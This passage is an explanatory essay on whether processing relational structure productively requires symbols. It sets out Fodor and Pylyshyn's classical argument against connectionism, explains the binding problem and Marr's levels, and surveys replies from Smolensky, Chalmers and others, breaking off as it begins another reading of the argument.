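# Does processing relational structure productively require symbols? The classical argument and the replies

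## What are symbols, relational structure and productive processing?

Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether thinking requires symbols. The dispute starts from people's ability to tell apart situations that contain the same things in different arrangements, even when the situations are new to them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that we can explain such abilities only if the mind operates on symbols, roughly as a computer operates on expressions in its memory. They were arguing against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Large language models are also neural networks, and they process and produce new sentences fluently, so Griffiths, Lake and colleagues revisit the argument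 in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025).

### The binding problem

Relational structure is who or what stands in which relation to what. A scene with a square above a triangle and a scene with the triangle above the square contain the same objects and the same relation, but they differ in relational structure because the objects have swapped places in the relation. Similarly, if R is a relation and a and b are two things, aRb and bRa have the same parts but a different relational structure.

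Now suppose that a system represents a scene by listing its features. The list is {square, triangle, above} for the first scene and {triangle, square, above} for the second. Order carries no information in such a list, so the two lists are identical, and any process that receives only the list must treat both scenes alike. This is the simplest form of the binding problem, which the psychologist Bradley Love defines in *Utilizing Time* as the case in which a system represents two different events or objects identically. In his example, a network switches on the units JOHN, HIT and TED for "John hit Ted", and would switch on the same three for "Ted hit John".

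The example with shapes goes back to Frank Rosenblatt, an early designer of neural networks, in 1961. As the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg retells it in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, one cell responds to a triangle anywhere, a second to a square anywhere, a third to any object in the upper half of the visual field and a fourth to any object in the lower half. An output cell has to signal a square in the upper half, but it can only check whether the "square" and "upper" cells are active together. This works when one object is in view. When a triangle is above and a square is below, all four cells are active and the output cell fires wrongly. People also make this kind of mistake when they see a display too briefly.

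Features that combine an object with its place, such as "square-on-top" and "triangle-below", distinguish the two scenes but become ambiguous when there are two facts to represent. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider someone who believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The features would be John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, where the agent does the loving or hating and the patient is its object. The same six features fit the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as "John-as-lover-of-Mary", remove this ambiguity, but 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs would require 100 million of them. These features would still not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

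Another drawback of ready-made combinations is that "Mary-agent" and "Mary-patient" are unrelated features to the system, even though both labels contain the word "Mary". What the system learns about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

A better solution would keep one representation of Mary and tie it to whichever position she occupies, which is called binding. The item is the filler and the position is the role, so in "John loves Mary" John fills the role of lover. The term "binding" comes from logic and rule-based computing, where a program binds a value to a variable, but the problem also arises in perception. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) lists several examples, including binding colour to shape, a voice to its source in a crowd, and sights to sounds in a single event.

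### Symbols and operations on form

Written language can easily represent the two scenes because a sentence has parts in a particular order. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon generalized this idea in their 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, which defines a symbol system. Symbols are physical patterns that can occur as components of larger structures, called expressions. An expression consists of instances of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

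An instance of a symbol is a token, and the repeatable pattern is its type. "The square is above the triangle" contains two tokens of the type "the" and one of the type "square". "The triangle is above the square" also contains one token of "square". These two tokens of "square" stand in different positions but mean the same thing, which was not possible with the feature "square-on-top".

A constituent is a meaningful part of an expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example "John ran and Mary jumped". One constituent of this sentence is "John ran", whereas the string "ran and Mary" has no meaning of its own and so does not count as one. Some representations have no separable constituents. One can delete the word "red" from the phrase "a red dog", but in a picture of a red dog, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points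 out, the same patch shows both the colour and the dog.

Because expressions have parts in an arrangement, a process can depend on the arrangement and not on what the parts are. Stating such a process requires variables. A variable is a placeholder, and its value is whatever fills the place on a given occasion. The rule "from 'X is above Y' derive 'Y is below X'" applies to the square and the triangle in either order, and also to a lamp and a table.

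Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a machine of this sort. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, the machine writes P. Given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", it writes "A or B or C". Given "(A and B) and C", it writes "A and B", which again has the form "P and Q", so it then writes A. P can be of any length or complexity, and the machine need not have processed the expression before. The machine also doesn't need a written copy of its rule, because the rule can be built into the way it works. The encyclopedia article stresses the same point about human reasoning.

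A structure-sensitive process is an operation that applies to a representation because of its form. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if its representations have constituents and its processes are structure-sensitive, and they mean both conditions literally. The symbol "Mary" is a physical part of the symbol "John loves Mary", present whenever the whole is, and the physical arrangement of the parts causes what the system does next.

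### How a network works

A network contains nothing that looks like an expression on a tape. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, which is also a number and may be negative. A unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and sets its own activation according to the sum. In symbols,

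activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and f is some simple function, for instance one that gives 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose Rosenblatt's output cell has a threshold of 1 and receives two connections, one from "square" and one from "upper", each with a weight of 0.6. If only one of the two is active, the sum is 0.6 and the cell does not fire, but if both are active, the sum is 1.2 and it fires.

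A network can learn these weights from examples, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual procedure. The weights start at random values. A training program presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. The most widely used method for calculating the changes is backpropagation, which also works for the weights of hidden units, which are between the input and output units. If training goes well, the network gives correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.

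Training alone cannot make the four-cell system distinguish the two scenes. Both produce the same four activations, so no choice of weights gives them different outputs. A network that receives the whole image can develop a hidden unit for "square on top", because the two images differ. But such a unit again represents a ready-made combination, and von der Malsburg objects that a network needs long training to acquire such units and that the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of neurons.

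Networks can represent an item in two ways. In localist coding, each item has its own unit. In distributed coding, a pattern over several units stands for the item, and the same units also appear in the patterns for other items. The table codes four fruits both ways. It then codes two pairs of fruits by switching on every unit used for either fruit in the pair.

| What is in view | Localist units: red apple, green apple, red pear, green pear | Distributed units: red, green, apple-shaped, pear-shaped |
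|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Green apple | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Red pear | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Green pear | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Red apple and green pear | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Green apple and red pear | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

The distributed code makes the red apple similar to the green one, so what the network learns about one can transfer to the other. It also needs only 20 units for ten colours and ten shapes, while the localist code needs 100. The distributed code's weakness is that the last two rows are identical. Greff and colleagues use this case of apples and pears to show that distributed codes still face the binding problem. The localist code avoids the problem here, but only because it has a unit for every combination of colour and shape. Love's JOHN, HIT and TED are also localist units, but they do not avoid it.

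The units in the table have convenient names, but units in trained networks usually don't. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, vowels and consonants each corresponded to a characteristic pattern over all the hidden units rather than to a single unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn caution against taking such a pattern for a structured expression, because its parts are not constituents unless they themselves mean something.

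### What transformers add

Most recent language models are transformers, a type of network for processing sequences. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, here words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Many layers then revise these lists in turn. The important addition is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Greff and colleagues observe that the architecture and weights of an ordinary network largely determine where information flows, and both are fixed after training. With attention, the content at one position helps determine which other positions supply it with information, so the flow changes with the input. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to a conventional computer looking up an address in its memory.

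Developers train such a model on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token. As a result, the model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Given "hot – cold, tall – short, early –", it can continue with "late" without any change to its weights.

### Productivity, systematicity and compositionality

Productivity is the capacity to form and understand an unbounded number of new representations with finite means. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence that grows one clause at a time: it is raining, someone knows that it is raining, someone else believes that the first person knows this, and so on without end. Processing is productive if it handles structures that the system has not encountered before.

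Systematicity is the fact that anyone who can have one thought can also have structurally related thoughts. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Systematicity does not require an unlimited number of possible thoughts. A language with ten names, the verb "loves" and no way of making longer sentences has only 100 sentences, but a speaker who can understand one of them may well be able to understand them all.

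Compositionality is a property of meaning in which the parts of a whole and the way they are combined determine what the whole means. This is why "the square is above the triangle" and "the triangle is above the square" differ in meaning even though they use the same words. Some authors, including Griffiths and colleagues, also use the word for the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. Correct performance on new combinations is more precisely called compositional generalisation. This term describes only behaviour, so a system might show compositional generalisation without having representations whose parts are symbols.

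### Marr's three levels

How a system behaves and what goes on inside it are separate questions. To help keep them apart, we can use the three levels of explanation for information-processing systems that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in *Vision* (1982). The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* uses the example of a cash register. At the computational level, we explain what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition obeys certain laws; for example, the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, we describe how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It may represent them as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Another register could use binary digits and different steps and arrive at the same totals. At the implementation level, we describe the physical machinery,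 which here consists of wires and transistors.

Suppose a person always concludes from "the square is above the triangle" that the triangle is below the square. The rule with X and Y correctly describes what this person computes, but it does not follow that the person's head contains tokens of "square" and "triangle" and a process that swaps their positions. That is a claim about the algorithmic level, and it needs separate evidence.

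Much of the dispute is about this step. Fodor and Pylyshyn place symbols among the representations that thinking operates on, and allow that a network of neurons may implement them. Griffiths and colleagues use symbols mainly at the computational level, to describe the problems that minds solve, and suspect that minds solve them in steps closer to those of a neural network. Both sides can therefore accept that the rule describes what the person does and that neurons do the processing.

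Marr uses "implementation" to mean the physical level of any system. In the debate about symbols, the word has a narrower sense. A network implements a symbol system if it realises that system's expressions and operations exactly. If its behaviour only comes close to the symbol system's, the network approximates it.

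## How does the classical argument get from human abilities to symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind uses symbols because symbols would best explain things people can do, such as understanding both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Their evidence is these abilities, rather than symbols observed in the brain. They argue that a mind with symbols would have the abilities as a matter of course, that a network without symbols would have them only by luck, and that nobody has offered another explanation. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It can strongly support a conclusion, but a better explanation can always overturn it.

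### Sources and targets

The two men said themselves that very little in the paper was new. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky had described the knowledge of a language as a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences. He took the idea that a language "makes infinite use of finite means" from Wilhelm von Humboldt's introduction to general linguistics (1836). Humboldt could not explain how a language does this, and Chomsky credits later work on the foundations of mathematics with the answer, which is recursion. A rule can apply to its own output, so a sentence can keep growing clause by clause. Chomsky also separated competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue affect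 only performance.

The view that intelligence requires symbols came from computer science. Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They put this forward as an empirical hypothesis, like the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and allowed that it could be false.

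In 1975, Fodor argued that people think in a "language of thought", an inner system of representations structured like a language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls his book the first book-length treatment of the idea. The idea has predecessors as early as Plato and Aristotle, and William of Ockham developed a detailed version in the Middle Ages.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against the connectionism of the 1980s, especially the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), in which the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues presented networks as a new basis for studying the mind. They also discuss Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's network models of perception and proof, Geoffrey Hinton's proposals for representing roles, and Paul Smolensky's theory that the exact laws of thought hold at a level below that of ordinary concepts.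 Fodor and Pylyshyn saw this work as a return to associationism, the old doctrine that one idea brings another to mind because the two have often occurred together.

### What the two sides agree on

Both sides believe in mental representations. Feldman and Ballard, for instance, built a network for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people see alternately in two orientations. The network's units stand for visual features of the drawing under each reading. Units for the same reading excite one another and units for rival readings inhibit one another, so the network settles into one of two stable states. The model makes sense only if the units represent something. Smolensky's "sub-symbolic" units also have a meaning, although each covers less than a word does.

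Fodor and Pylyshyn think a Classical machine must write out the material its rules work on but need not write out the rules themselves, so the dispute is not about whether the mind contains written rules. A Classical program that analyses sentences, for example, has to represent the structure of each sentence explicitly, but it need not contain a written grammar. They think some rules must be built into the machine's workings, because a machine that had to consult a written rule before every step would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

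The fact that neurons form a network does not show how the brain's representations are organised. A conventional computer is also physically a network of elements that switch when their input passes a threshold, with electrical activity almost everywhere at once, but it operates on symbols at the level at which it handles representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allow a Classical system to perform many operations at the same time.

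### The two defining claims

The remaining dispute is over how representations are structured and how processes use that structure. The Classical view is that some representations are atomic, with no meaningful parts, and others are molecular, with constituents that may themselves be atomic or molecular. It also holds that molecular representations are compositional in meaning and that processes are structure-sensitive.

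Fodor and Pylyshyn take these claims to constrain the brain itself. They describe a mapping F that assigns a physical state to every expression. It is not enough for F to give each atomic symbol a state of its own, because the structure of an expression must also correspond to something physical. For any expressions P and Q, the mapping therefore has to satisfy a condition such as

F[P and Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]),

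where B is some physical relation between the state for P and the state for Q. Applying the condition twice to "(A and B) and C" gives

F[(A and B) and C] = B(B(F[A], F[B]), F[C]).

The relation that joins A to B also joins "A and B" to C. It need not be physical closeness, because a computer can store neighbouring symbols of an expression far apart in memory as long as it treats them as neighbours.

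A system is not Classical if its expressions have parts but its behaviour doesn't depend on them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the philosopher David Hume, who thought of ideas as something like pictures. A picture of a horse contains pictures of parts of a horse, so Hume's ideas had structure. But association links whole ideas by how often they have occurred together, regardless of their parts, so Hume had no process that used this structure.

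### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines to show what the two claims exclude. The Connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B", with connections to a node labelled "A" and a node labelled "B". A node is either one unit or a group of units that together represent something. The machine infers A from "A and B" when activation passes from the "A and B" node to the "A" node.

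The Classical machine is the one with the tape, which writes A when "A and B" appears there.

Both machines produce the same output for this input. But the expression "A and B" on the tape contains a token of "A", whereas the "A and B" node only activates the "A" node and does not contain it. Nodes in the network are related only by how activation and inhibition flow between them. This difference matters when the machines have to handle "C and D". The tape machine needs no change, but the network needs three more nodes and the connections between them, and nothing in the existing network determines what those connections should be.

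The labels in a diagram of the network are there only for the reader. This is easy to overlook because the label "A and B" contains the letter A, but if we renamed the nodes "1" and "2", activation would flow exactly as before. By contrast, changing an expression on the tape changes what the tape machine does, even if the new expression means the same. "Not (not-A or not-B)" is logically equivalent to "A and B", but it does not have the form "P and Q", so the machine would not write A. Labels can guide an engineer who is wiring a network, as they do in Ballard's network for proving theorems, but the network does not use them when it runs.

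Distributed coding does not supply the missing constituents either, because the parts of a pattern need not mean anything. If fifty neurons together make up the "A and B" node, it does not follow that some of them mean A.

When a network represents a concept by a set of small features, often called microfeatures, the parts of the representation do have meanings. The pattern for CUP, for example, may include a unit for "has a handle". The objection here is that "has a handle" belongs to the definition of a cup and is not a part of the symbol for one. Similarly, "bachelor" means "unmarried man", but the expression "is a bachelor" does not contain the expression "is an unmarried man", whereas "John loves Mary" does contain the word "Mary".

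Hinton had suggested representing a whole fact as a set of features, such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, with subsets in place of constituents. Such a set becomes ambiguous when it has to represent two facts. Some of its subsets also match no constituent. For example, no phrase of "John loves Mary" corresponds to {John-subject, Mary-object}. A connectionist could give the features internal structure, but that would bring back constituents under another name. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that nobody had indicated any other way to get the effect of structured symbols in a network. They were judging the literature as of 1988 and did not prove that other ways were impossible.

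### The argument from productivity

The oldest argument for constituents is Chomsky's argument about language, applied to thought:

1. There is no limit to the number of different thoughts that a person could in principle have.
2. A person's mental resources are finite.
3. Finite resources can yield an unlimited number of representations only if the system builds them out of parts, with rules that it can apply repeatedly.
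4. Therefore, mental representations have constituents.

No observation can establish the first premise directly, because a person has only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime. The premise is an idealisation that depends on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend it by comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has learned to add has learned a method for every sum, although nobody could finish a sum with a trillion digits. As with sums, people often handle long sentences better when they have more time, stronger motivation, or pencil and paper. The natural explanation is that these aids support memory and attention without changing the person's knowledge of the language. The idealisation also helps in building theories, because it rules out explaining an ability as a stored list of every question with its answer.

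In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland denied that unbounded capacities are "of the essence of human computation", and pointed to the trouble people have with sentences that nest one clause inside another. Fodor and Pylyshyn disagree, and think that a network could never be productive because its memory cannot grow without rewiring. But an opponent who rejects the argument's first premise has no reason to accept its conclusion, so they leave productivity undecided and rest their case on a premise that does not require unbounded capacities.

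### The argument from systematicity

That premise is systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate by imagining someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry in a phrase book is independent of the rest. But native speakers who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John.

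Speakers learn words separately, like entries in a phrase book. A speaker can know the word "cat" and never have heard of a "deciduous conifer". Systematicity is a feature of the way speakers combine words, and grammar explains it. Suppose a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, in that order, make a sentence. Since "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. A speaker who has mastered the rule and knows these words can understand all four. If the speaker then learns the name "Sally", the number rises from four to nine, whereas someone relying on a phrase book would have to learn the five new sentences separately. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would not imply understanding another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does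 not imply knowing the word "tree".

So far this is an argument about sentences, and linguists had long used it to show that sentences have constituents. To carry it over to the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn assume, as they say most psychologists do, that to understand a sentence one must be able to think the thought it expresses. People who understand both sentences about John and the girl must then be able to think both thoughts. The argument about thought runs as follows:

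1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same holds for thoughts in general.
2. To have a thought is to have a mental representation that expresses it.
3. If the representations of the two thoughts consist of the same parts, combined in the same way but in different positions, we should expect the ability to form one to come with the ability to form the other.
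4. If the representations have no parts, we have no reason to expect this.
5. There is no other explanation of why the abilities come together.
6. Therefore, mental representations have constituents.

Connectionists accept the second premise because they believe in representations. The fifth premise makes the argument an inference to the best explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn state it only in a parenthesis: "there don't seem to be any others on offer". *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, a later commentary, restates the argument in a similar way, presenting a complex mental representation with JOHN, MARY and LOVES among its constituents as "the best empirical explanation" of why people who grasp one thought can grasp the other.

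The conclusion is about how a thought is represented, not its content. Both sides agree that the thought that P and Q is complex and has the thought that P as a part. A connectionist can accept this and still represent the whole thought with a single node, much as a ship can send a long message with a single flag. The complexity of what people think is therefore not enough to support the conclusion, so the argument needs the facts about which abilities people have together.

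Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind without systematicity "punctate", meaning that its abilities would be isolated from one another. Such a mind might be capable of exactly 74 unrelated thoughts. They think a theory that allows for such minds is profoundly wrong, because it is no accident that punctate minds don't exist.

The argument reaches the same conclusion as the one from productivity but assumes less, because even a connectionist who regards human capacities as strictly finite can accept its first premise. The paper's evidence for that premise is mostly informal. Fodor and Pylyshyn appeal to what one does and does not find among speakers. They also cite Steven Pinker's 1984 evidence that no child goes through a stage of building noun phrases one way before the verb and another way after it. They extend the claim to animals too, but admit that this is an empirical question on which they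 are "prepared to bet".

### The argument from compositionality

When the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand another, the two sentences also have related meanings. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", but might not understand "the cat is on the mat". Shared words explain this only if they keep their meanings. If "loves" meant loving in the first sentence and something else in the second, a speaker could understand the first without understanding the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore add a principle of compositionality, that a word makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression in which it occurs.

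The principle fails for idioms. Someone who knows the words "man", "kicked" and "bucket" cannot work out from them that "the man kicked the bucket" means that he died. As one would predict, understanding this idiom is not linked to understanding "the man kicked over the bucket", although the two sentences differ by only one word.

"Brown cow" follows the normal pattern, since a thing is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and it is a cow. "Red square", "child prodigy" and many other phrases work the same way. To explain this pattern, we have to assume that "brown" is a constituent of "brown cow", that putting an adjective before a noun often has the force of "and", and that "brown" means the same in the phrase as it does on its own. If its meaning could change, "brown" might mean brown before a noun and dead after "is", and then it would not follow that a brown cow is brown.

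Applied to the mind, the argument has these steps:

1. The sentences that a speaker understands together are related in meaning, and many phrases entail their own parts in a regular way.
2. The explanation is that sentences share constituents that keep their meanings.
3. People use sentences to express thoughts, so their abilities to think these thoughts must also come together.
4. People can think only what their mental representations can express.
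5. Therefore, the best explanation is that mental representations also share constituents that keep their meanings.

Smolensky rejected constant meanings. He expected a network to represent coffee differently depending on whether it had learned about coffee from cans, trees or people, so that the representations would have only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid because "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout and that relation is transitive, meaning that if it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. If "slower than" meant one thing for turtles and rabbits and another for rabbits and Ferraris, the conclusion would not follow.

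The two relations are both transitive, but that similarity is not enough to make the inference valid. "Furrier than" is also transitive, yet we cannot conclude anything about the relative speeds of turtles and Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris". A defender of family resemblance would have to say what kind of similarity is enough, and Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of no such account.

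Their own principle requires only approximate sameness, though, so they have to allow for some variation. They suspect there is less of it than people think. For example, they conclude that "chicken" has two meanings, and that the context selects one in "feed the chicken" and the other in "chicken to eat". If the words "feed the" could turn the name of a food into the name of an animal, they argue, "feed the pork" would be a way of talking about feeding pigs, and it isn't. This answer suits "chicken" better than "coffee", since Smolensky was not claiming that "coffee" is ambiguous. The reply about turtles is stronger, because it applies to any theory on which meanings shift and inferences still hold.

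### The argument from the systematicity of inference

Inference matters to Classical theorists because formal relations between sentences can match relations between their meanings. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" entails "Mary went to the store" because of what the sentences mean: the first cannot be true unless the second is. The second sentence is also a constituent of the first, so a machine that responds only to form can detach it, and the result will be true if the original sentence is. Logicians have found formal rules of this kind for many inferences, including the step from "Rover bites" to "something bites". Fodor and Pylyshyn describe Classical cognitive science as the attempt to extend this approach to thinking in general, including everyday reasoning.

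On this approach, the inference from "P and Q" to P and the inference from "P and Q and R" to P are the work of a single operation on a single form. This leads to a prediction, and to the fourth argument:

1. People who can draw some inferences of a given logical form can generally draw others of the same form.
2. If mental representations have a logical form and mental processes respond to it, this is what we should expect.
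3. If every premise has an atomic node of its own, any selection of these inferences is equally possible.
4. Therefore, the best explanation is that mental representations have a logical form and that mental processes respond to it.

A network that simplifies conjunctions of both two and three members would be easy to build, but so would one that simplifies conjunctions of two and not three, because the node for "P and Q" and the node for "P and Q and R" have nothing in common except their labels. In a network that learns, a connection between two nodes usually grows strong because they were active together during training or because of feedback on their activity, so the network's abilities would depend on the examples it was trained on. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine minds that can simplify conjunctions with one, three or five members but not with two, four or six, and minds that simplify only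 premises they acquired on a Tuesday.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that longer premises can be harder for reasons unrelated to logic, so it would prove little if someone could draw an inference from a premise naming two people but not from one naming four. They point out that nobody infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from "John and Mary and Susan and Sally went to the store", yet fails to infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". Length could not explain such a failure, because the person can already handle a longer premise.

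### A list and a generated set

Fodor and Pylyshyn regard the arguments from systematicity, compositionality and inference as much the same argument. In each case, a theory with structured representations needs extra assumptions to allow for gaps in a mind's abilities, while a theory without them needs extra assumptions to rule gaps out. They trace this to the difference between a list and a generated set. A list can contain any collection of items, but a generated set contains whatever its rules produce from its basic elements, so you can't remove one member without changing something else.

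If John and the girl are the only people, there are four possible thoughts about who loves whom. A list may include or leave out each of the four, which makes 16 possible lists. Eight of them contain the thought that John loves the girl, and four of those eight lack the thought that the girl loves John. By contrast, a mind might have the concept of loving and form its thoughts by putting any person it can represent into either position. If it can represent nobody, it has none of the thoughts. If it can represent only John, or only the girl, it has one. If it can represent both, it has all four. This makes only four possibilities, and the only one that includes the thought that John loves the girl also includes the other three thoughts.

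A connectionist could respond that networks are compatible with systematicity. Engineers can follow a policy of never giving a network a node for aRb without also giving it one for bRa, and a theorist can add the postulate that all networks in living brains are like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede the compatibility but say it is not enough, because the postulate restates the fact that needs explaining. Nobody designs brains according to a policy, so the theorist must specify a mechanism that ensures that every brain with one ability has the other, and explain how nature produces only systematic minds. Connectionism's general principles include no such mechanism. In their view, the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity is Classical architecture, which requires constituents.

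They describe the result as "something close to a demonstration", but the argument can be that strong only if nothing other than a Classical architecture could make minds systematic. Anyone who found another mechanism that did so, and showed that it needed no symbols as parts, could accept every fact about John and the girl and still reject the conclusion.

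## Which two questions does the argument raise, and what answers are there?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument raises two questions, and discussions of it often confuse the two. The first is whether a system must contain symbols and operate on them to process relational structure productively. The second is whether a network can do such processing and, if so, whether it has become a symbol system or works in some other way.

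If a network learned to understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and every other sentence of that form, that would prove that networks can process relational structure productively. Symbols might still be necessary, though, because the network may have developed them during training. Even if every network failed, that wouldn't prove symbols are necessary, since some other kind of system might succeed without them.

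### Four positions

One position is that productive processing needs symbols and that networks lack them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue this about the networks of the 1980s when these are treated as theories of thinking. The psychologist Gary Marcus later reached a similar conclusion about common kinds of trained network, using evidence about whether they can apply a rule to new items.

Others agree that symbols are necessary but think that networks can implement them. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that networks can do this, and mention David Touretzky's BoltzCONS, a network designed to reproduce features of the programming language LISP. Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, call their version "symbolic connectionism". Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also want networks to implement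 symbolic systems, although they disagree with Fodor and Pylyshyn about what follows. The philosopher Eric Lormand expects any network that explains systematicity to have a language of thought, but he adds in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) that it need not be a familiar one. A network could have symbols with other symbols as parts without resembling any existing program.

The third position is that symbols are unnecessary because networks process relational structure in other ways. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, and the philosopher David Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, defend versions of it. Both try to encode and use sentence structure without separate tokens of the words, Smolensky with tensor products and Chalmers in an experiment with active and passive sentences. Griffiths and colleagues are close to this position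 but still use symbols to describe the problems that minds solve.

Finally, one can reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn overstate how productive and systematic people are. If they do, there is less for symbols to explain. Rumelhart and McClelland gave this reply about productivity when they denied that unbounded capacities are essential to human computation. Chalmers, more mildly, accepts that thought is compositional but thinks this matters little for perception, motor control, categorisation and much else.

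| Position | Are symbols necessary? | What can networks do? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks lack the symbols they need | Yes | Too little, as they stand | Fodor and Pylyshyn, on the networks of the 1980s; Marcus, on common trained networks |
| Networks can implement symbols | Yes | The full task, by realising a symbol system | Lormand; Holyoak and Hummel; Chater and Oaksford; Fodor and Pylyshyn, as a possibility |
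| Networks work by other means | No | The full task, without Classical constituents | Smolensky; Chalmers |
| The abilities are weaker than the argument assumes | Not shown | Perhaps all that people really do | Rumelhart and McClelland, on productivity |

### The dilemma for network theorists

Fodor and Pylyshyn end their paper with four routes connectionists could take. They could insist on unstructured representations, but then they could not explain productivity and systematicity. They could combine structured representations with association, as Hume did, but then no process would use the structure. They could offer networks as a theory of how the brain implements a Classical system. Or they could limit networks to some mental processes, probably statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt makes up much of thinking.

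Later writers condense this into a dilemma. In the philosopher Murat Aydede's version (*Language of Thought*, 1997), a connectionist theory either postulates structured representations with structure-sensitive processes or does not. If it does not, it fails to explain systematicity, so it is false of the abilities that are systematic. If it does, it describes an implementation of a Classical system and offers no rival account of thinking.

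Fodor and Pylyshyn regard the second outcome as a demotion for networks. They compare it with geology, where scientists who study the molecules that make up rocks and rivers do not claim to have a new theory of geology. Networks that implement symbols would likewise leave the existing theory of thought unchanged.

The dilemma holds only if thought is systematic, any system with structured representations and structure-sensitive processes is Classical, and psychology can ignore implementation. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

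### Does the argument rule out too much?

Chalmers objects that the argument against networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn state it, would also apply to networks that implement a Classical system. They first argue that a localist network cannot have compositional representations, then say that distributing the coding changes nothing relevant. Since every network uses either localist or distributed coding, it would follow that no network can have compositional representations.

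But some networks can operate on compositional expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example is based on a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape, which can operate on such expressions. One can build a network that implements a Turing machine, at least if the tape is finite, so the network can operate on them too. Everyone in the debate accepts this, including Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Chalmers also puts the point in terms of sets. Let C be the set of all networks, I the networks that implement a Classical system, L the localist networks, and N the networks that cannot have compositional representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to conclude that

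N = C − I,

but their steps lead to N = C, which is false because I has members and none of them belongs to N. If we grant them the case against localist networks, all they have established is

L ⊆ N ⊆ C − I.

N includes the localist networks and excludes the implementations. The distributed networks that connectionists care about are in neither group, and the argument does not establish which of them belong to N.

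To exempt implementations from their argument, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have to identify what makes them an exception and show that no other network has it. Chalmers compares simply adding the exception to the reply of a scientist who "proved" that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when someone mentioned the Earth, said that she had proved it for all the others. If her proof never mentioned anything special about the Earth, it was faulty, and a correction that allows for life on Earth may also allow for it on other planets.

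There is a reading of the argument on which this escape clause is built in:

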